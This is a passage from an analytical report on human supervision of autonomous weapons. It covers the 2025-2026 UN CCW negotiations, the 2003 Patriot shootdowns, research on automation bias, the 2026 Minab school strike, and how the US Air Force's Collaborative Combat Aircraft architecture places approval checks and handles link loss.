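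The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a "rolling text" from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries said in September 2025 that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 said so a year later.

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combines the two rival terms. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should provide it through several measures:

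- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission settings without a person, including through machine learning during the mission
- timely deactivation by people, or a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself, or both
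- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects"

The desert munition could meet all of these requirements. Its commander sets the area and the time, its library stays fixed during the flight, and it could shut itself down after 40 minutes. The draft would not solve the cease-fire problem, because it would accept that shutdown as an alternative to a recall signal.

The last measure could be stricter than the US directive. Soldiers are not "military objects", so a literal reading would rule out autonomous attacks on people. But the clause's stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians, and a state that wanted to target soldiers could argue that the phrase was loose drafting for "military objectives", which include enemy fighters.

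The draft also distinguishes obligations from recommendations. It *prohibits* attacks on civilians and the use of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. Existing law already forbids much of this. Under the draft, states *should* adopt the measures for human judgement and control, but they *must* have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. This requirement would make it harder to blame a mistaken attack on the machine and end the inquiry there.

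Delegates had agreed to the December clauses only provisionally, and the group adopted a different report on 4 September 2026, so the clauses show only what delegates were close to accepting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations. Morales's *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper Público, concluded that the report defined autonomous weapons but weakened control over them.

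The definition changed between the December draft and the September report. The draft described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator performing those tasks. The report referred to weapons and components "operating together", and to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

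According to EJIL: Talk!, the group's chair maintained that the new wording on components meant the same as the old. The blog disputes this, with good reason. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The station is not functionally integrated with the battery, but the two could be said to operate together.

The change matters most for networks such as Britain's Digital Targeting Web, where the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that attacks it may change from mission to mission. As long as people select each target, the network is not an autonomous weapon under the UN wording. If software selected targets, even briefly, it could be hard to say which parts of the network belonged to the weapon. The wording at least covers combinations of software and munitions, where CSIS worried that US policy had a gap.

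### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group's report went to a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a bloc of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

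The two governments gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, but the sequence of drafts supports the complaint that the treaty's supporters gave up most of what they wanted. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those terms, and by half past three they were gone from the text.

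The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the instrument is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

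The Swiss view has some merit, because the group now has to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But any party can still block the text or insist that it remain voluntary. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions succeeded this way, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed out of both treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could set a standard for its members without binding several of the states most likely to field such weapons.

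The general law of war applies to all these states in the meantime, but the specific rules on supervision are national. The table lists each country's public position on supervision.

| State | What counts as autonomous | What a person must decide | Who approves the weapon | What binds the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No official definition | Enough for "context-appropriate human involvement", which can include setting limits beforehand | No dedicated senior review known; AI officers oversee compliance | JSP 936, which the ministry can rewrite; Article 36 |
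| France | Fully autonomous: can change its own rules beyond the set framework | The limits within which a partially autonomous weapon acts | No dedicated process known to be public | No specific internal rule known to be public; Article 36 |
| Germany | Excludes people completely from decisions about its use (2018) | Not specified, but people must not be excluded entirely | No dedicated process known; parliament's budget committee votes on large contracts | No specific internal rule known to be public; Article 36 |
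| Israel | No official definition known to be public | Human judgment at some stage; analysts examine targets that software proposes | No dedicated process known to be public | Military directives that are not public; not party to Article 36 |
| China | Has five characteristics, including indiscriminate attack and self-learning | Whether to suspend an "acceptable" weapon, at any time | No dedicated process known to be public | No specific internal rule known to be public; Article 36 |
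| Russia | Unmanned, "other than ordnance", and works without an operator | Left to each state | No dedicated process known to be public | A 2022 concept whose full text does not appear to be public; Article 36 |

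## Whether people can supervise weapons in practice

Rules on supervision assume that the person responsible for a weapon can step in. That takes time, accurate information, a working link to the weapon, the authority to stop an attack and a willingness to question the machine's output. If any of these is missing, supervision may meet the rules but fail in practice. For example, an operator with a reliable off switch won't use it if the screen shows an enemy missile and the operator has been trained for years to trust the screen.

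Unlike the desert munition, air defences and targeting software give people a chance to intervene. An air-defence operator may have only seconds to do so, while targeting staff may have days, but also hundreds of targets to check.

### A time budget

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon. A ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres a second, so the crew has 20 seconds before it hits. The defensive system needs 8 seconds to establish a track and 2 more to send it to the operator's display. The operator takes 7 seconds to read the display and decide. That leaves 3 seconds for the ship to fire and hit the missile.

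If two missiles arrive together, the system can track both at once, but a single operator has to judge them one after the other.

| Seconds after detection | First missile | Second missile |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | System establishes a track | System establishes a track |
| 8–10 | Track reaches the display | Track reaches the display |
| 10–17 | Operator decides | Waits for the operator |
| 17–20 | Ship has 3 seconds to stop it | Operator begins to decide |
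| 20 | Would hit the ship | Hits the ship |
| 24 | | Operator would have finished deciding |

Even cutting the time needed to establish a track to 4 seconds would not help enough, because the operator would finish judging the second missile at the moment it hit. To keep the 3-second margin for both missiles, the radar would have to detect them 27 seconds before impact, at 8.1 kilometres. A second operator would solve the problem for two missiles but not for ten.

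If the weapon needs approval for each shot, the second missile gets through because nobody approves the shot in time. If the weapon fires unless someone stops it, the ship can defend itself, but the operator has only 7 seconds to veto two shots. Letting the weapon fire by default therefore shifts risk from the crew to people in nearby aircraft that it could mistake for missiles.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that autonomy is most useful in the conditions where automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, is worst. This may be because an operator with 7 seconds to decide has little to go on except the machine's label for the object.

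### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In the first case, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, three times the total time available in the example above.

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot crew's radar showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The software had compared the aircraft's flight profile with criteria based on many such missiles from around the world, and the criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

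The crew then checked the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should answer a coded radio query automatically. The system did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

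The crew could have waited, and the inquiry found that the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had the authority to fire in self-defence and followed their rules of engagement.

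A second loss, on 2 April, shows why extra reviewers may not help. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that one Patriot battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, where staff made the same mistake. Seconds later, operators at a second battery also took the jet for a missile and concluded it was heading for them. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch that killed the pilot.

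Three groups had looked at the contact, but they were using the same type of system and hearing one another's conclusions, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent identifications would have been. The public summary did not explain why they mistook the jet for a missile. It said soldiers had violated the procedures for preparing to launch, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a repost of an NBC report.

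The US and British governments emphasized different causes of the Tornado's loss. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, doctrine and training, isolation, and IFF procedures. The British account is more useful for designing supervision, because an aircraft's IFF will sometimes fail and a safe system has to allow for that.

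The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. The system's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period.

With a ratio like that, even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. If it misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 4,000, it would raise about ten false alarms along with the nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong more than half the time. The actual result was better, but two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were against friendly aircraft.

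The Army had some warning that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley (2007) found that a series of operational tests had shown the problem. Software upgrades did not fully fix it, and operator training did not cover it. Crews practised routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's inquiry called the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

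Hawley attributes much of this to a gradual change in the operators' job. As engineers automated more of Patriot, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it, but their training and procedures did not change to match. They had to handle whatever the software could not, although designers had paid little attention to what that would be or whether people could do it. I find this explanation more convincing than blaming the crews, who did what the Army had taught them.

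Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over decisions to fire. Hawley also quotes the board's recommendation that training include "unbriefed surprises". This recommendation goes further than Directive 3000.09's general requirement for adequate training, because the surprises give operators practice at noticing when the machine is wrong.

More control would also have carried a risk, because a slower procedure might have saved the two aircraft but let a missile through. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The board judged this a substantial success.

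The problem extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea. Its strike group had arrived a week earlier, and an unexpectedly early Houthi attack had put the crew under stress. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many issues, some of them systemic, so it would be wrong to treat the shootdown as a simple case of automation bias.

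### Experiments on automation bias

Accident inquiries can't show how often undue trust causes mistakes, because nobody investigates the many occasions when operators trusted a machine and it was right. In an experiment, researchers can change the machine's advice and see whether people change their answers.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants made identifications in a national security scenario, then could change their answers after receiving advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn varied how much testing or training the adviser was said to have had. A control group received no advice.

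People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how much people relied on the advice.

If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make operators more likely to defer to a machine. But the researchers surveyed members of the public, partly to avoid the influence of expert training. That helps when comparing countries but makes the study a poor guide to Patriot crews, whose training was a large part of the problem. The participants also didn't risk being killed if they rejected a correct warning.

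The comparison with a human adviser is useful because people defer to colleagues as well as to machines. Relying more on a well-tested adviser can be sensible, but it becomes a bias when people keep following the advice despite good evidence that it is wrong.

An experiment with serving crews would therefore need to measure how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Suppose a machine classifies 100 objects and gets 95 right. An operator who accepts everything makes five mistakes. A more sceptical operator catches four of the machine's five errors but also overrules ten of its correct classifications, and so makes 11 mistakes.

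These figures are invented, but they show why frequent intervention doesn't prove good supervision. The consequences of each mistake also matter. If the four errors the sceptical operator caught were airliners mistaken for targets, and the ten wrong rejections only delayed attacks on trucks, that operator did far better. During a missile attack, the ten wrong rejections could let a missile sink the ship.

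### AI-assisted targeting in 2026

Staff who use targeting software usually have more time per decision than an air defence crew, but many more decisions to make. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many people worked on these targets in parallel, and some had been on lists for years, so the average does not show how long anyone spent checking a particular target.

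On 16 September 2026 the US House's bipartisan Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon. Their warning about risk is reasonable, but it does not show that software moved too fast for people to check it in any particular strike.

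Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly argues that the speed and scale of AI-assisted targeting defeat the precautions meant to protect civilians, and that decision aids weaken their users' judgment. Just Security cites reports that Israeli operators often treated the Lavender system's recommendations as though they were human decisions. Israel says that analysts examine each target independently, which contradicts those reports.

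The best-documented American case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. Other counts range from about 150 to 175. The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

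The United States was almost certainly responsible. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that at least one US missile had hit the school and that the military had evidence of this almost immediately. The administration had not directly accepted blame.

The claim that planners used old information is also well supported, though not officially confirmed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of American reporting, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick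 thousands of targets* gives a similar account, based on a Los Angeles Times report.

The role of AI is much less certain. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven, the military's targeting platform, to identify the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted in the Oman Observer).

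Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance and probably taken from a list that US forces had built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

By September the reporting had changed. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old imagery and staffing cuts. CCTV's summary adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

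The March and September accounts are compatible. People could have put the base on the list long before Maven existed, and later staff could still have assumed that Maven would warn them if the entry was out of date. The reported fault was in what staff expected of the software, so "Pentagon blames AI" is a misleading summary. There is no public evidence that software selected the school.

Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing. A written statement of what the software checks, and who checks everything else, would have been a simple precaution.

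The known failures at Minab were mainly failures of information. They do not fit the idea of a machine moving too fast for anyone to intervene. In a hypothetical case, 20 reviewers each working 12 hours a day for two days could spend almost 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. That is enough time to open a recent satellite image and notice a football pitch, but it helps only if the reviewer knows that the file is old or has been told to look. A shorter list might still have made each entry easier to check.

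Publishing the Pentagon's findings could settle much of this. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

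### People also misjudge

A fair assessment of machines compares them with the people who would otherwise do the work. Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon before the House Armed Services Committee, said that when Project Maven began, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Tired people miss things, and software that directs their attention to the right moment could improve their judgment. Software that compared every target with recent imagery might also have caught the mistake at Minab.

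Direct comparisons of accuracy are scarce. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a republished news report, says that Maven correctly identifies about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The report gives no date for the test, and image recognition has improved quickly, so the figures may not reflect the accuracy of the version used in 2026. They also don't show how well analysts do with Maven's help, which would be the most useful comparison.

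In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a human error during a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. The fight had already lasted twenty hours when radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but it hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

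The mistake resembles the loss of the F/A-18 because in both cases several reports agreed and the person in charge took that as confirmation. No machine advised Ramos, so this kind of error can also happen without automation. Ramos accepts that an AI system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

Even so, Ramos would not let a machine make the decision in close combat on the ground. Civilians, rubble and camouflaged fighters are mixed together there, and a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in "low-clutter environments", such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace.

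The distinction is sensible, but Ramos's reason for it is open to doubt. Ramos argues that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment in close combat, which is a strong prediction about a technology that keeps improving. A safer reason is that nobody has shown a machine can do the job reliably. This would leave the question open to evidence and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to field the weapon.

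The Patriot losses also show that altitude is a poor measure of clutter. The sky over Iraq in 2003 was structured airspace with nothing to hide behind, yet friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. A better measure is how many harmless objects a weapon will meet for each real target, and how closely they resemble it. By that measure, open ocean with no other traffic suits an autonomous weapon much better than the approach to a busy air base.

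Ramos would have machines inform the decision and a person make it. This works for a platoon leader who can pause to ask why two reports conflict, or a targeting officer with half an hour for each file. In the 20-second example, the operator already needs all 7 seconds to read the display and decide, so a warning about conflicting data would help only if it came with an instruction on what to do.

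## How open architectures divide the control of an unmanned combat aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are unmanned jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. A fighter pilot's order to fire a CCA's missile has to cross a radio link and then pass through software that two companies may have written. The aircraft use an open architecture, a design with published interfaces between its parts, so that one supplier's part can replace another's. How the architecture divides the work also determines where a person or a fixed limit can stop an attack.

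### Two aircraft and three software suppliers

The Air Force is buying two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, whose prototypes are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. It awarded production contracts for both on 17 June 2026 and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The eventual goal is about 1,000. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) puts the 2032 target at 500 or more.

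Both prototypes have now fired a missile. In July a YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a digital target, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The YFQ-42A fired its missile at the end of November, also at a digital target, according to Stassis's *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026). A digital target exists only in software, so these tests showed that the aircraft could carry out an order to fire, but not that the missile would hit the right object in a crowded sky.

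The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission autonomy separately. Mission autonomy is the software that determines what the aircraft does on its mission, while other software keeps it flying. Six companies may compete to supply mission autonomy: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace (part of RTX) and Shield AI. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI have funding to develop their products, called Lattice, Sidekick and Hivemind respectively, for the first aircraft.

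The three are competing in two six-month phases. After the first, the Air Force will keep two suppliers, or possibly one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027, but can buy licences from any of the six over the next six years.

Operators' feedback and performance in combat will partly determine how much the Air Force pays for a licence. This could give operators some influence over the displays and warnings they depend on, if the Air Force asks about those as well as results.

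### Who decides to fire

The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator makes the decision to release any weapon. In the same statement, General Dale White said the aircraft can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

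These statements are compatible if the operator picks the target and the software then handles the manoeuvring, timing and launch. Anduril's account of the July test fits that reading. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Lattice took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. Under Directive 3000.09, that makes the aircraft a semi-autonomous weapon system, because a person selected the target.

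"Pilot-defined parameters" could also mean something much broader. A pilot might authorise the aircraft to attack any enemy fighter that enters a certain area in the next ten minutes. The pilot would have decided to allow the use of weapons, but the software would select the target, which would make the aircraft an autonomous weapon. There is no public evidence that the Air Force plans such a mode.

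If it did, the aircraft would usually need senior review. However, an unmanned jet that automatically fired back in self-defence while an operator watched might avoid review under the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The Air Force's assurance currently rules this out, but it was given in a press release and would be easier to withdraw than a rule.

The statement also promises that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". This can't be literally true, because an enemy can jam the link between them.

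### What the government owns

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the standard that makes the software replaceable. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026), an Air Force briefing, describes it as a government-owned messaging standard that does not depend on a particular aircraft. The government owns the definitions of the messages that parts of the system exchange, while suppliers keep their own software and license it to the Air Force.

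The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) divides control of an unmanned combat aircraft into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. The aircraft's manufacturer provides the flight autonomy, which performs the primary flight functions. Another company can provide the mission autonomy, which handles tactics and the mission as a whole. The manufacturer then integrates the mission software into the aircraft.

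Suppose the aircraft needs to observe a contact from the north. The mission software requests a route to a point north of the contact, and the flight software calculates the turns, speed and throttle settings. The request doesn't depend on how the aircraft's control surfaces work, so in principle the mission software can send the same request on an FQ-42 or an FQ-44.

A-GRA also has to connect the mission software to the operators' command system and to the aircraft's mission systems, such as its sensors. Liu and Noble list making these systems work together as a goal of the standard, and describe a government test harness that checks the interfaces. Such a test can show that software sends the right kind of message, but not that the decision behind the message was a good one.

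The main reason for separating the two kinds of autonomy is airworthiness, or whether an aircraft can fly safely. If new mission software can't interfere with flight-critical parts, engineers can update it without repeating all the work that showed the aircraft was safe to fly. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, which announced the publication of A-GRA in July 2026, presents this as a central benefit. Whether the updated software also needs new approval as part of a weapon is a separate question.

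Separation alone doesn't make the flight software reliable. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, and General Atomics resumed test flights about six weeks later with a software fix.

Government ownership could help oversight because the Air Force can require every supplier to use the same message for approving an attack. Liu and Noble also promise operators a common display for different unmanned aircraft. Operators would then not have to learn a new way to refuse an attack each time the Air Force changed suppliers.

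An open interface does not necessarily let outsiders inspect the software behind it. Investigators could read a message in which mission software identified a contact as an enemy fighter and still not know why it did so. The directive requires relevant personnel to be able to audit the technology, so the Pentagon needs contracts that give it access to suppliers' internal records and test data.

### Related standards and the law

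Several other standards cover neighbouring parts of the system.

| Standard | What it mainly connects |
|---|---|
| Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) | Mission autonomy with flight autonomy, operators' command systems and mission systems |
| Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA) | The hardware and software of mission systems, such as sensors and processors |
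| Open Mission Systems (OMS) | Replaceable subsystems and software services; an older standard |
| Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) | Command and status messages between aircraft, ground systems and other equipment |
| Universal Armament Interface (UAI) | An aircraft and the weapons it carries |
| Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA) | The parts inside a munition, such as its seeker and guidance |

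OMS established much of the approach. It divides a mission system into "units of replaceability", which can be hardware or software. Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*, a page on the government's site for these standards, describes OMS as now part of AMS GRA, but Liu and Noble's June briefing still listed some of that merger as work for releases from July 2026.

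The Air Force Research Laboratory's *OAM Brochure* says that OMS offers "Plug and Talk", not "Plug and Play". Two compliant parts can exchange messages, but engineers still have to make them work well together. Contractors need to document their products' external interfaces and resource use, but don't have to disclose how those products work internally.

Differences between versions of UCI could cause problems for human oversight. According to Liu and Noble, programmes have added their own extensions, so messages need translating between versions. A translator could pass on an approval to attack but drop its expiry time. UCI 3.0 should reduce this risk by giving everyone a common core set of command messages.

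Since 2019, section 4401 of Title 10 of the US Code has required major defence programmes to use a modular open system approach as far as practicable. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes A-GRA as such an approach, designed to keep the service from depending on one vendor. The law is meant to promote competition, innovation, easier upgrades and compatibility between systems, but a programme could comply fully and still give operators a poor display or too little time to refuse an attack.

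### One order, step by step

In this example, an F-22 pilot leads one unmanned jet on a patrol, and the commander wants to keep enemy fighters out of a block of airspace for an hour. Public documents describe parts of the route an order would take, but not every check along it. The last column therefore shows where designers could put a limit or a human decision, whether or not the Air Force has done so.

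| Step | What happens | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | The commander sets the area, the hour, the permitted targets and the rules of engagement | The commander narrows or withholds permission before take-off |
| Task | The pilot sends an order, such as "search the northern half" | The pilot gives no order; the aircraft rejects orders from unauthorised senders |
| Mission autonomy | Software turns the task into a route and a plan for the sensors | The software rejects plans that break the limits on area and time |
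| Flight control | The manufacturer's software flies the route | The aircraft refuses unsafe manoeuvres or a route across the boundary |
| Sensor report | The aircraft sends the pilot a track, with its likely identity | The pilot notices that the track is old, uncertain or friendly |
| Request for consent | The software proposes an attack on that track | The software can go no further without an answer |
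| Operator's answer | The pilot approves or refuses | The pilot refuses or doesn't reply, and the aircraft holds fire |
| Release and record | The aircraft checks the approval, fires and saves the data | A separate weapon lock finds no valid approval |

The Air Force has tested much of the second, third and fourth steps in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* described an October 2025 rehearsal in which an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 drone standing in for a CCA. A year later, an F-22 pilot commanded an actual CCA, a YFQ-44A. 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, reported that the pilot sent the aircraft high-level tactical orders, and that its onboard software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

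The software interprets the pilot's orders, so the less detail the pilot gives, the more the software has to decide. Two suppliers' programs could both obey an order to search the northern half of the area, but one might switch on the aircraft's radar and reveal its position while the other only listened for signals. Before a mission, pilots need to know what their particular software will do when an order leaves out details.

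Liu and Noble list "geozone management" among the high-priority objectives for flight tests. A geozone is a mapped boundary that software can check against the aircraft's position to limit where it flies. Storing the boundary in both the flight software and the mission software would be sensible, because a fault in one alone would not let the aircraft leave the permitted area.

An attack can begin with a request for consent from the software or with an order from the operator. In the July test, by Anduril's account, the operator tasked the aircraft to engage. Requests carry more risk of automation bias, because a pilot who receives one may simply agree with the software, whereas a pilot who picks a track and orders an attack has to form a view of the target first. Requests are quicker when there are many targets, but the display should at least show the evidence against the software's identification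 as well as the evidence for it.

An approval also needs to apply to one particular target. Suppose the pilot approves an attack on track 17 and the approval is good for 30 seconds. Five seconds later the sensors lose the contact, and 20 seconds after that they find one 5 kilometres away. A jet flying at 250 metres a second could have covered that distance, so the software labels the new contact as track 17, but it might be another aircraft. The approval still has 5 seconds left, so an expiry time alone doesn't prevent an attack on the wrong aircraft. The approval should also lapse whenever the unmanned aircraft loses the track.

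The designers' most important choice is probably where to put the final check that someone approved an attack. If the mission software both proposes the attack and checks for approval, one fault could defeat both functions, and replacing the software's supplier would also replace the check. A weapon lock built and tested separately from the mission software would avoid both problems. The Air Force's briefings describe strong isolation for flight-critical parts but do not describe the approval check as one of them.

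Liu and Noble also plan to streamline messages sent over the air, including acknowledgements, authorisations and the frequency of status reports. Shorter and fewer transmissions use less of the radio link's capacity and are harder for an enemy to detect. But these messages show a pilot whether the aircraft received an order and later prove who approved an attack, so designers should remove them last.

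The record seems to be one of the less mature parts. Liu and Noble describe a minimum viable product for a mission debriefing tool. A useful record would contain the track the pilot saw, the software version, the request, the answer and the time of each. It should also include refused requests, since they would show how often the software proposed attacks that people judged wrong.

### If the link fails

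The Air Force does not appear to have published what these aircraft do when they lose contact with their operators. Its assurance that only a person decides to release weapons implies that an aircraft out of contact must not begin an attack that nobody has approved. The right response otherwise depends on how far the order has got:

- **Before approval.** The aircraft holds fire. It can finish harmless parts of its task, such as searching, or fly home by a route agreed beforehand.
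- **After approval but before launch.** The aircraft either cancels the approval or keeps it for a few seconds.
- **After launch.** The missile continues to its target, and cancelling the approval no longer helps.

The middle case is the hardest. Cancelling the approval lets an enemy save itself by jamming the link at the right moment, but keeping it means that a pilot who then recognises the target as friendly can't call off the attack. The directive would allow the aircraft to fire, because a person selected the target, but cancelling seems the better default wherever friendly or civilian aircraft might be nearby. In airspace that contains only enemies, a commander could permit a short delay before cancellation, but should have to give that permission before take-off.

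A second operator might be able to take over when the first loses contact. The aircraft would then need a clear rule about whose orders to follow, and the new operator should have to approve the attack again. Otherwise, each operator might assume the other had checked the target.

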